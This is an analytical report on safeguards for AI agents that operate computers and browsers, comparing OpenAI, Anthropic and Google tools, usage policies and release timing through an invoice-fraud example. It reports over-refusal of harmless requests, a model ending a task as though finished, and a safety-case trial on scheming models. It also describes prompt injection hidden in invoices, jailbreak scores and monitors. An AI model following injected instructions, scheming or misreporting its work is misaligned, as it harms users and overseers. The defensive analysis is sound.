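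Anthropic's computer-use tool gives no comparable verdict on each action. It returns an action, such as a click, and the customer decides whether to run it. A customer that finds groups of actions hard to supervise can tell the API to return one at a time, which slows the agent down but gives the customer a natural place to ask for confirmation. Claude in Chrome, by contrast, runs a classifier on every action.

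A model's training may also lead it to ask for confirmation on its own, without sending a formal safety check. In another forum post, *How to Acknowledge "Confirming action with user" When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a customer reports that OpenAI's older model did this in its reply. The customer's program got stuck because it had no check to acknowledge. When the customer repeated the request, the model ended the task as though it had finished. A firm needs code to answer formal checks and code to pass the model's questions to the user.

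| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on incoming content | Safety checks on the computer tool | Classifiers on tool results | Scan of screenshots |
| Runs by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it does | Returns a warning for the customer to acknowledge | Steers the model to verify the instruction | Blocks execution |
| How a customer can avoid it | Acknowledge it automatically | Ask support to turn it off | Leave it off |
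| Check on proposed actions | Confirmation policy that the model follows | None described beyond training | Decision to allow, confirm or block |
| Who shows the confirmation to the user | Customer | Customer | Customer |

### Confirmation policies that customers write

Until GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its computer-use models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) says that OpenAI trained the new model to follow two policies: OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions, and one that an API customer can write in the developer message (the customer's standing instructions to the model). If the two conflict, OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the sources of instructions, determines which prevails.

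OpenAI now writes its own policy in the system message, both in ChatGPT and in the API, so it can correct a bad rule quickly without retraining the model. In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented the customer's policy as a way to set the model's safety behaviour for different levels of risk tolerance.

The software firm could use such a policy to make the agent stricter, for instance by requiring confirmation before it changes any supplier's details. It could also try to loosen the rules, perhaps by letting the agent pay known suppliers up to €500 without asking. OpenAI's system card does not specify which actions OpenAI's own high-risk policy covers, so the firm would have to test whether the model followed the firm's policy. The €500 rule would also go against OpenAI's advice to confirm every financial transaction.

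At launch, API customers had more control over the policy than users of OpenAI's own products, and could make their agents ask more or less often than ChatGPT did. OpenAI said it could now let those users adjust the policy, for example by making it stricter in some areas, but it did not offer them the feature.

There is little evidence on how well GPT-5.4 follows these policies. OpenAI ran a revised confirmation test on GPT-5.4 and earlier models, but its account of the test does not mention policies written by customers. Earlier, when OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it reported that the agent asked for confirmation in 94% of relevant cases, up from 92%, and in all the financial transactions in the test. Those figures are for a model following the single policy it was trained on, so the software firm can't use them to estimate how often GPT-5.4 would follow an unfamiliar rule about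 suppliers and €500.

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.4* suggests some caution about relying on the model's default behaviour, which it describes as "observed defaults, not guarantees". It offers a sample policy under which the model proceeds with reversible, low-risk steps but asks permission before steps that are irreversible, affect the outside world or require sensitive information it doesn't have. The guide lists irreversible and high-impact actions among the areas where the model still benefits from explicit prompting.

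Google had a similar feature earlier. Its October 2025 model card says it trained Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to follow customers' instructions about when to ask for confirmation. Google also supplies a long sample instruction that has the agent fill in the whole payment form and stop just before pressing the last button. Stopping there lets the clerk check the actual payee and amount on the screen.

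OpenAI seems to have kept the feature in later models, at least in practice. Its June 2026 guide, written for GPT-5.4 and its successors, includes text about confirmations that customers can adapt for their agents' instructions. Its newer guides, for GPT-6 models, still include this text but do not repeat the system card's account of two trained policies. In June, OpenAI told customers to treat confirmation policy as part of product design, but it now tells them to enforce the rules in their application and environment, because instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them".

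For payments, it is better to use code that blocks the payment button until the clerk approves. A written policy reaches the model as text, just as an attacker's instructions do. If the model misreads the page or is misled by the attacker, it may not detect that the policy applies. The code avoids this weakness, provided the programmer has identified the right button.

### What toolkits and hosted services add

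A firm can use a toolkit to avoid some of this work. OpenAI's software library for computer use runs the agent loop, and the customer supplies a "driver", the code that reads the screen and performs permitted actions. The library can call the customer's approval routine before each action and stop after a set number of steps. Both features are useful for adding safeguards, but the customer still has to decide what the approval routine permits.

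One of OpenAI's examples uses a fictional page for collecting a parcel. The driver allows only screenshots and a left click on one control. It also checks the control's position again just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval. A firm that writes its own loop could easily miss this problem. For example, a clerk might approve a click on "Cancel" on a bank's page, and the layout might then shift and put "Pay" in the same place.

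In another example, the model fills in a visitor's badge. The approval routine lets it type only the name "Mira" and press only the button that creates the badge. The software firm could write a similar rule for payments, with a list of approved account numbers in place of the name. The model could then propose any account, but the driver would reject any that weren't on the list.

OpenAI also offers a more restrictive tool called Decisions, which has the model choose from actions the customer has fully specified in advance. For an invoice, the options might be to pay a particular supplier's stored account, reject the invoice or send it to the clerk. An attacker who controlled the model's choice could still cause a wrong payment to a real supplier, but could not add an account of their own. The firm's application must still approve and carry out the choice.

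OpenAI lists companies such as Browserbase and Daytona that rent out remote browsers or desktops, and it suggests using their network rules to limit which sites the agent can reach. OpenAI also hosts a browser itself through its Agents API. A remote environment keeps the agent away from the firm's own computers, but it cannot detect a fraudulent payment on the bank's website.

Google's Agent Development Kit, another toolkit, includes a confirmation dialog, but the bug report by anant-acog shows that developers can't fully rely on it. The user clicked "Yes", but judging from the error, the toolkit did not pass the acknowledgement on to Google's API, and the task failed. Because the user had given permission, the failure was mostly an inconvenience. It would be more dangerous, and harder to notice, if a toolkit sent an acknowledgement that nobody gave.

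Anthropic's toolkit denies unapproved tool calls by default. Anthropic's hosted service does not include the computer-use tool, but for firms that run the agent loop themselves, the company provides a sample implementation that runs in a container. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* comes with a newer demonstration.

Customers don't have to use the container. Whenever a request includes the computer-use tool, Anthropic's API adds instructions that describe the environment as sandboxed, even if the customer has connected Claude to an ordinary office computer full of private files. These instructions may help Claude understand its tools, but they don't isolate the computer.

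### Whether cloud platforms carry the same checks

Anthropic's computer-use tool is available through the company's own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Only Anthropic's API and Google Cloud have the current version. The other platforms offer earlier versions that are still in beta.

Anthropic says its injection classifiers run automatically for customers who use the computer-use tools. It lists no exceptions by platform, but it also doesn't say that the classifiers run on every platform. AWS runs the model on Bedrock, so a check on Anthropic's servers may be absent there. A firm that plans to use Bedrock should ask AWS or Anthropic whether the classifiers run there, and test the answer with a harmless injection.

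Google's safety decisions seem to carry over to its cloud business. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes the same loop, including actions the safety system blocks and actions the user declines to confirm. It lists Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash as models to use. If the rule in Google's developer documentation also applies there, customers who choose the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview can't turn on injection detection.

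### The invoice agent as a checklist

The table sorts the safeguards for a bare API build, in which the software firm writes its own loop and runs its own environment. "Inherited" protections come with the model or run by default, though some apply to only one developer. The last column lists protections that the developers describe for their own products but not for their computer-use tools.

| Part of the job | Inherited | Optional | Must be built | Unavailable to customers |
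|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Training against injection; OpenAI's safety checks; Anthropic's classifiers | Google's screenshot scan | Checks on text extracted from PDFs | Operator's screen monitor (product closed) |
| Signing in to the bank | – | – | A way to sign in without showing the model the password | ChatGPT's password form and phishing check |
| Making the payment | The model's trained requests for confirmation; Google's safety decisions | Custom confirmation policy; OpenAI's toolkit for approvals | The clerk's confirmation screen; list of approved accounts | Claude in Chrome's classifier on every action |
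| Limiting the damage | Google's block on known dangerous sites | Sample containers; hosted browsers | Limits on sites, network access and steps; logs | The blocklists in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products |
| Dealing with abuse | The developer's checks on the firm's account | – | Checks on the firm's own users | – |

The "inherited" and "optional" columns are both empty in the sign-in row, and sign-in is probably the easiest part of the job to get wrong. Anthropic's guide suggests putting the username and password in the prompt if the agent must log in, and warns that logging in raises the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI tells customers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots. The software firm could have the clerk sign in by hand before the agent starts, or have its own code fill in the password field without involving the model. Both methods help protect the password,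 but they do less to protect the money because the agent still has an open bank session.

The list of approved accounts would do most to stop the fraud in the example. If the firm's code compares the account number with the supplier's stored details before it presses the button, it blocks the payment even if the model follows the hidden text, the classifier misses it and the clerk approves the payment without checking. A general-purpose browser agent has no such list unless someone gives it one, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't know who the wholesaler's suppliers are. The accounting-software firm probably does, so if it builds the check, its agent could be safer for this job than the finished product.

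## Reading the usage policies and integration guidance

The accounting-software firm could protect its invoice agent with a list of approved accounts, but the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not require it to. Its obligations are spread over several documents, and some of the most detailed instructions are not binding.

### Which documents bind the customer

An API customer has a contract with the model developer. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, lets a customer build applications on the API and offer them to its own users. A usage policy adds rules to that contract about what people may do with the models, and service terms add conditions for particular products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's agreement if the two conflict, so a firm that reads only its agreement could miss the rule that applies.

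Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who use Claude Code, firms that build on the API or reach Claude through a cloud platform, and the users of those firms' products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also apply across the company's products and services. The same basic rules therefore cover first-party and third-party agents, and both the software firm and the clerk must follow them.

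Google's rules depend on how the customer accesses the model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) do not govern direct use of Google Cloud, which has its own service terms. Both sets of terms incorporate Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans dangerous and illegal uses, but their other clauses differ. A firm that moves its agent from one route to the other should reread the terms, even if the model stays the same.

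Technical documentation, help pages and system cards contain most of the practical instructions, such as running the agent in a sandbox or keeping passwords out of screenshots. These are normally advice, but a contract can attach consequences to ignoring them. Google's cloud terms make the customer solely responsible for disregarding safety instructions or documentation. Google also promises to cover customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, but a customer can lose that cover by disabling filters or ignoring instructions that Google supplies for responsible use. The promise would not cover a wholesaler whose money was stolen, but it gives customers a financial reason to follow some of the advice.

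### Bans, duties and advice

The three companies' rules on medical advice show the difference between a ban and a duty. Google forbids API customers from using its models to provide medical advice. Anthropic allows it, but a qualified person must review each recommendation before the patient receives it, and the patient must know that AI produced it. OpenAI bans tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This rule is worded as a ban, but a customer can comply by involving a professional, so it works as a duty. Sorting clauses by what the customer has to do is therefore safer than sorting them by their wording.

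OpenAI's main rule on agents needs the same treatment. It bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, which in practice is a duty to provide the review. The areas include employment, housing, insurance, medicine, and financial activities and credit. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* applied the rule to high-stakes "decisions". The current version, effective since 20 November 2026, applies it to actions, which OpenAI defines as including decisions, transactions and submissions. This suits agents better, because an agent can do harm through a step that people wouldn't usually call a decision. OpenAI does not specify who must do the review, or whether one person can approve a batch of actions at once.

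Anthropic sets out its requirements more exactly. They apply to what it calls high-risk recommendations in 11 areas, such as credit, housing, employment and public benefits. Before anyone delivers such a recommendation as advice or acts on it, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some wholly favourable outcomes, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for a reduced payment or an approval with conditions.

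These duties were narrower in August 2025, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited them to outputs that consumers receive and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such exclusion and covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current policy to 12 November 2026. In 2025, an API customer that sells employers an agent for rejecting job applicants could have argued that its dealings were between businesses, but that argument would now be hard to make.

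Google's terms for the Gemini API include a specific duty for agents, which is that customers must not automatically bypass a request for human confirmation. The duty applies only when there is a request. If Google's system fails to recognise a payment and requests no confirmation, this clause does not require the customer to ask the clerk anyway. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a machine-written summary, describes a wider requirement for human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions in areas such as employment and healthcare. Customers should check that summary against Google's own wording before relying on it.

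Some clauses assign responsibility without requiring any particular safeguard, so a firm with none could still comply if it was lucky. Google makes API customers "solely responsible" for what an agent does, and for deciding whether it suits the task, authorising its access to data and systems, and supervising it. Anthropic makes customers responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with its policy, with no exception for an agent that an attacker has tricked.

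A customer who buys a finished agent still has this responsibility. The terms for the business edition of *Gemini Enterprise*, Google's own agent product, make the customer solely responsible for configuring and supervising agents and for everything they do. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI changed its terms in September 2026 so that people who deploy its "Dots" agents must set limits on the agents, monitor them and bear liability for their transactions. OpenAI was stricter in one respect with users of its own product, telling users of ChatGPT agent not to automate investment transactions at all. On paper, the wholesaler would therefore have much the same responsibility with either invoice agent, but the finished one would come with more safeguards.

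In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic encourages API customers to apply safeguards comparable to its own in sensitive settings. This is advice, so a customer that does nothing has broken no rule, and "comparable" is vague. The safeguards can't be identical, because API customers have no access to the probes in Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic's computer-use tool comes without the action classifier from Claude in Chrome. Customers would have to get a similar result by other means, and they would need to know how well Anthropic's safeguards work to tell whether they had succeeded.

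### Disclosure, isolation and sensitive accounts

Anthropic has the clearest rule on disclosure. Any consumer-facing agent that communicates directly with people outside the customer's organisation must tell them that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The disclosure need not name Claude. The rule also covers low-risk agents, such as one that chats with shoppers about delivery times. OpenAI's usage policy bans deceit and impersonation, and forbids customers from implying that an AI holds professional credentials, but it has no general requirement to tell users they are talking to AI.

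None of the three companies' policies requires a sandbox for an agent that uses a computer, but Anthropic requires similar safeguards for physical equipment. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, and no person approves its commands, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model's output.

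That last requirement is good engineering, and it would make sense for software too. A firm can enforce a cap on payments in its own code, much as it can limit the speed of a robot arm, but Anthropic's policy requires the speed limit and leaves the payment cap to the customer. It is reasonable to be strictest about physical injury, though in both cases a model that misreads its situation may also misjudge its own limits. Google requires less for hardware. Its customers accept the risk of using its robotics models and agree not to use them for safety-critical work.

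For sensitive accounts, the binding rules mostly concern permission. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page with examples, prohibits using an agent to enter another person's account with stored credentials without authorisation, or to make unauthorised or fraudulent payments. Every example on the page is a prohibition, and none covers the wholesaler's problem of how to protect an account that the agent has permission to use. The documentation's guidance on passwords and logged-in sessions is advice and isn't binding.

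The invoice agent falls mostly outside Anthropic's high-risk duties. Anthropic's financial category covers investment recommendations and personal taxes, with credit and insurance listed separately. Anthropic excludes business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, as well as carrying out a decision that a person has already made. It is less certain whether OpenAI's policy covers the agent. A transfer is a transaction in a financial area, but the rule covers only steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other consequential interests. A routine payment to a large supplier probably has no such effect, but wrongly withholding payment from a self-employed driver might. OpenAI gives no threshold in euros, so a cautious firm would have the clerk approve every payment, as OpenAI's documentation advises.

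### Who checks, and what follows a breach

Until October 2022, OpenAI made customers wait for approval before launching an application. Two weeks after ending that rule, it also stopped requiring them to register applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. It has since brought back prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model to power its own features is exempt, so the software firm can launch its invoice agent without approval.

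The prior checks that remain mostly apply to customers who want fewer restrictions. Google may review applications that use less restrictive safety settings. Anthropic has verification programmes for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who need adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. But a customer that never builds a confirmation screen has no reason to contact the provider.

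Monitoring is better at detecting banned uses than at checking whether customers carry out their duties. A model developer can see a request to write malware in the text that reaches its servers, but it cannot see whether a customer skipped a required human review, because the review would take place in the customer's office after the model had replied. Anthropic could see a recommendation to reject a job applicant without knowing whether a trained recruiter had read it carefully, or at all. Even a record of approval would be weak evidence that the review was "meaningful", given that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they saw.

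Google is slightly better placed to detect a bypassed confirmation, because the customer sends back an acknowledgement. If acknowledgements regularly arrived a fraction of a second after the model's reply, Google could fairly suspect that no person was involved. Google does not describe any such check. Under its terms for paid use of the Gemini API, Google logs prompts and responses only to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to make legally required disclosures. The confirmation rule is in a different document, so read literally, the terms do not cover using those logs to enforce it.

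All three companies combine automated detection with some form of review. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems backed by human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which concerns violence, explains that reviewers look at context because automated systems can miss intent. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This process works better against a malicious person than against a careless firm whose individual requests all look ordinary.

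| Rule or advice | Who can check | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: human review of high-stakes actions | OpenAI, from activity on its service | During or after use | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right to appeal |
| Anthropic: qualified review and disclosure | Anthropic's Safeguards Team | During or after use | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination |
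| Google: no automatic bypass of confirmations | Google, if it examines acknowledgements | After the action | Breach of contract; the clause names no penalty |
| OpenAI: approval for services offering direct model access | OpenAI | Before launch | Refusal, or loss of access |
| Advice in documentation and system cards | Nobody outside the customer, as a rule | – | Usually nothing; on Google Cloud, responsibility for the result and possible loss of cover |

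Google's cloud terms allow immediate suspension for a suspected breach of the clauses on building competing products or models, reverse engineering, and services for people under 18. They do not single out poor supervision of an agent in this way, though Google may have wider powers elsewhere in its agreement.

Suspending a third-party agent can also harm customers that did nothing wrong. If the software firm loses its access, every wholesaler that relies on it loses its invoice agent. Anthropic's option to warn or slow down an account is useful here, though neither measure would recover a payment.

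### Who should add the safeguards

There are good reasons to leave some safeguards to customers. The software firm knows that its agent should pay only suppliers, which clerks may approve a payment, and which accounts the agent can reach. The model developer would have to guess all this from the text and screenshots it receives. Anthropic's own exclusions also depend on such knowledge. Explaining how a treatment works counts as general information, but applying the explanation to one patient triggers the duty of review, even though the two answers could be almost word for word the same.

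Uniform controls would also block legitimate work. Requiring confirmation before every purchase makes sense for the wholesaler, but it would stall an agent that tests an online shop overnight with fake money. Operator's early restrictions made it refuse far more harmless requests than the model it was built on. If a model developer imposed the rules its riskiest customers need on everyone, the model would be worse for the other customers, and some of them would move to a competitor with fewer rules.

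However, leaving safeguards to customers wastes effort. Every firm that builds a payment agent has to write its own confirmation screen, and each can make the same mistake, such as asking once per turn when the model has proposed several actions. A fix made by one firm does not reach the others. Firms also differ in expertise. Anthropic employs security engineers and still let project settings run code before the user had agreed to trust them, so a small accounting-software firm will probably do worse. And because nobody checks, a careful firm has trouble proving that it is careful. Buyers notice that its confirmation step slows the agent down, but they don't notice that a rival's agent lacks a check until money goes missing.

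Because customers know the task, there is a strong case for letting them write the rules that depend on it, such as which suppliers are genuine. That knowledge helps less in detecting hidden instructions, which look much alike in an invoice, an email or a web page. The model developer can also learn from attacks on all its customers at once, so the case for leaving detection to customers is weaker. Anthropic's default classifiers already follow this division, while Google's optional screenshot scan follows it less closely.

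### Safety cases that customers can build on

Even a competent customer needs to know how far it can trust the model. Companies in high-risk industries often set this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model developer could write a "component" safety case covering the model alone, which the customer could use as part of a safety case for the whole agent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that customers would benefit from component safety cases and that developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply them.

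They reached this conclusion partly through a trial with a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The researchers studied the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is meant to serve. They chose this risk because Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already published a safety case on scheming that could stand in for a component case. Google DeepMind had written that case for use inside Google, and the researchers examined what happened when another company tried to rely on it.

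The part about oversight did not transfer. The researchers withdrew the justification that RobotCorp had inherited from Google's case and developed a new argument about oversight of the code. The argument that people would catch a scheming model inside Google depends on Google's reviewers and monitoring, and RobotCorp has neither. A customer that copied the conclusion without having the same oversight would be claiming a safeguard it didn't have.

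The new argument included a claim about taking the agent down, and the researchers raised three challenges to its timing. RobotCorp might respond too slowly after detecting a problem. The model's capabilities might grow during the period the claim was supposed to cover. And some of the agent's code might already be in robots RobotCorp had shipped, where switching off the agent would not remove it. Google could hardly have dealt with the last challenge in a case about its own internal use. So even with a good component case, the customer would still have to write a substantial part of the argument.

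Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to decide which parts of someone else's case a customer has to understand. The decision-maker may rely on an argument they cannot reconstruct, but must state why that trust is justified. They also list everything they do not fully understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they must close the gap, state a reason for trusting someone else on it, or treat it as a reason not to go ahead. Other gaps are acceptable.

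In the trial, this work changed the system's design and the decision itself, as well as the paperwork. But the evidence is limited because RobotCorp is fictional, the researchers were testing a method that one of them had helped devise, and nobody took the tests they wrote to check a decision-maker's understanding. The trial shows that the approach is workable on paper for one kind of risk, but not that a busy company would follow it or that its agents would be safer if it did.

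The register would still be useful to the accounting-software firm. The firm cannot know how Anthropic's injection classifiers work inside, but this matters little for this particular fraud if the firm has a list of approved accounts. Otherwise, its decision to launch depends on the classifier, and it would need evidence from Anthropic about how often the classifier misses an attack and under what conditions Anthropic measured this. The firm would expect to find that evidence in a component safety case.

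## Comparing product-first and API-first releases

The accounting-software firm doesn't control when it gets a new capability. The wholesaler's clerk might get the capability in a finished product months before the firm can build with it, or the firm might get it first. Either order can seem cautious. Releasing the product first keeps the capability behind the model developer's own safeguards, while releasing the API first lets programmers try it before the general public does.

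### Releases since 2024

The table covers announced releases, including pilots open to only a few people. A dash means there was no wait, or the sources cited here give no reason for it.

| Capability | First route | Second route | Wait | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | API, October 2024 | Claude in Chrome pilot, August 2025 | About 10 months | Browser agents needed better defences against injection |
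| Google's browser agents | Project Mariner, December 2024 | API (Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), October 2025 | About 10 months | – |
| Operator on GPT-4o | Product, 23 January 2025 | API, 11 March 2025 | 47 days | Close monitoring of early use; extra risks in the API |
| Operator on o3 | Product, 23 May 2025 | API stayed on GPT-4o; GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March 2026 | About 9 months | – |
| GPT-5-Codex | Codex, 15 September 2025 | API, 23 September 2025 | 8 days | – |
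| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex, mid-December 2025 | API, 14 January 2026 | About 4 weeks | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex, 5 February 2026 | API, 24 February 2026 | 19 days | Opening the API "safely" |
| GPT-5.4 with computer use | Codex and API, 5 March 2026 | – | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT and Codex, 23 April 2026 | API, 24 April 2026 | 1 day | The API needs different safeguards |

The three longest waits involve agents that operate a computer or a browser. Waits for the coding models lasted days or weeks. In March 2026 OpenAI combined coding and computer use in one model, and the only later wait in the table lasted a day.

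### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic opened computer use to API customers in October 2024 but did not pilot its own browser agent, a Chrome extension, until August 2025. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a controlled test with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans on 18 December.

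Anthropic limited its initial release because of prompt injection. Its new defences had roughly halved the success rate of injection attacks, but it did not consider that good enough for a general release. It wanted to fix known weaknesses first, and it argued that internal tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the attacks they encounter there. It asked for testers whose work was neither safety-critical nor sensitive.

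For ten months, API customers could build browser agents on Claude and offer them to the public, while Anthropic was not yet willing to offer one itself. Anthropic recognised at least part of the problem. It wrote that browser agents were already appearing, which made the safety work more urgent, and promised to share what it learned with anyone building one on its API.

One defence of this order, that the first computer-use models were too clumsy to do much damage, weakened as the models improved. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use lists Anthropic's own scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, as 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 61.4% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models came out in 2025, the second while the Chrome pilot was still running. The agents that customers could build were getting much better while Anthropic was holding back its own.

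Google instead started with its own product, giving a small group of testers Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent, in December 2024. It opened Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to API customers in October 2025. The model card does not explain the interval. Google kept the API version narrow. It optimised the model mainly for web browsers, did not yet support control of a whole operating system, and offered the model only through a tool whose proposed actions pass through Google's own monitor. This is a compromise between product-first and API-first release, because Google gives API customers the capability but keeps one of the controls.

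### How Operator and its API version diverged

OpenAI released Operator to a limited group in January 2025 so that it could monitor real use and strengthen the safeguards before a wider release. The underlying model reached the API 47 days later as a research preview, available only to selected customers in usage tiers 3 to 5. These tiers depend mainly on how much a customer has spent. Spending may indicate serious intent, but it isn't evidence that the customer knows how to build a sandbox.

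OpenAI gave four reasons why the API was riskier than the product:

- The model made more mistakes outside a browser. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld.
- Customers could rewrite the system message, which made jailbreaks easier. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to break its rules.
- Customers could connect the model to an ordinary computer, where it would meet more injected instructions and could do more damage by following them.
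- Customers could automate spam or fraud in bulk.

Before opening the API, OpenAI had testers look for these extra risks. They tried to persuade the model to do things it normally refuses, provoke harmful mistakes outside the browser, and find sensitive tasks where it failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI concluded that the existing safeguards helped but did not rule out mistakes or misuse by customers. It kept Operator's checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites, gave customers a container to start from, and expanded its monitoring for jailbreaks and suspicious patterns of use.

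On 23 May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a version of o3, one of its reasoning models, but left the API version on GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) announced both decisions in an addendum to the o3 system card, without explaining why API customers would not get the new model.

The o3 version did better on most of OpenAI's safety tests. It refused every illicit task and every prohibited financial task in the test sets, compared with 97% for the older model. It also refused 13% of harmless requests, down from 30%. Injected instructions worked on it in 20% of test scenarios, down from 23%, a small difference on a set that originally had only 31 scenarios.

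The largest gap was in resistance to jailbreaks, but the comparison is uncertain. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of common attacks, the addendum gives 0.97 for the o3 version and 0.37 for the older Operator. In January, OpenAI reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for ordinary GPT-4o, using a score based on the most effective tenth of the attacks. OpenAI may have rescored the older model or mistakenly copied GPT-4o's figure into Operator's column. If the two measures are comparable at all, the older model would be well behind even at 0.66.

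API customers therefore kept the model that was probably easier to jailbreak, in the setting where OpenAI had warned that jailbreaks were easier to attempt. This is hard to see as a safety measure, though one possible argument is that o3 is good at writing code, and an API customer could have given it the terminal and coding environment that OpenAI left out of the new Operator. o3 may also have cost too much to run, or OpenAI may not have wanted to change a model that customers had already built on.

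The split seems to have lasted until GPT-5.4, which brought computer use to Codex and the API on the same day in March 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, against 72.4% for people. One customer reported that the model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time across about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites, compared with 73–79% for earlier computer-use models. This is a testimonial from a launch announcement, but it gives some idea of how far API customers had fallen behind. As well as catching up in capability, they gained more control over the safeguards because they could now write their own confirmation policies.

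### When OpenAI gave safety as the reason

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced on 5 February that the model was available on paid ChatGPT plans and promised to "safely enable API access soon". It was the first model that OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model could carry out a whole cyberattack alone, but took precautions. It could redirect risky requests to the older GPT-5.2, and security researchers could apply for fuller access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was also offering $10 million in API credits for work on cyber defence, though the new model was not yet in the API.

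OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of API updates, records the model's arrival in the API on 24 February. But GitHub (2026) had begun adding it to Copilot, a third-party coding assistant, on 9 February, including the version that works as an agent. Administrators at business customers had to switch it on. OpenAI was therefore willing to let the model leave its own products within four days, so long as it went to a large partner. This may be sensible, since it is easier to agree on safeguards with one company than with thousands. But it means the wait for API access protected more against unknown customers than against third-party agents as such.

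OpenAI gave a more explicit reason for the GPT-5.5 delay. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) said that "API deployments require different safeguards" and that the company was working with partners and customers on the requirements for serving the model at scale. The API opened the next day.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), updated for the API release, describes some of these safeguards. A customer can attach a "safety identifier" to each request to show which of its own users sent it. If one wholesaler used the invoice agent for fraud, OpenAI could act against that wholesaler without cutting off the software firm and its other customers. For customers that handle a lot of security work, OpenAI arranged either to keep material its classifiers flagged as a severe risk or to exchange information about threats. OpenAI has less need for these measures in ChatGPT, where it already knows which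 account sent a request.

So the stated reason is believable, because the API did need different measures. But OpenAI could hardly have designed and tested them in a day, so it must have done most of the work beforehand. The delay looks more like time for final preparations than a period of observation. The identifier is also optional, and customers did not get a dashboard showing blocked requests by identifier until June.

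The delays do not match OpenAI's risk ratings very well. heise online's *GPT-5.3-Codex* puts the release of GPT-5.2-Codex in mid-December 2025, so API customers waited about four weeks, over the holidays. They waited 19 days for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI considered more dangerous. GPT-5.4 had the same High cybersecurity rating as GPT-5.3-Codex but reached the API without delay. OpenAI reused and extended the safeguards it had introduced with GPT-5.3-Codex, which may explain why it no longer needed the extra time.

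### Later releases, to November 2026

OpenAI's API changelog entries for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September don't mention a safety delay. The changelog lists only API dates, so it doesn't rule out a short wait for GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra entered the API on the day its rollout began. With GPT-6.1 Sol, some users of the finished products had to wait instead, because OpenAI started with Pro subscribers in ChatGPT Work and Codex before extending access to cheaper and company plans.

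OpenAI added a new safeguard to the API along with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, "misalignment monitoring" checks for problems while an agent works, and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. It covers only supported requests, and because it runs in the background, an agent could finish a harmful action before the monitor reacts.

Other safeguards arrived after the capability they were meant for. OpenAI's hosted Agents API opened in public beta on 10 September and gained computer use on 29 September. Automatic review, similar to Auto-review in Codex, followed on 30 October. Only eligible projects can use it, and customers have to turn it on and pay for the extra model use. A firm that built a browser agent on the service in the month before automatic review arrived had to handle website approvals and sign-ins itself, without it. Model release dates don't show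 this kind of gap, because a customer may get the newest model on the first day and still wait weeks for the controls.

### What a company learns from watching its own product

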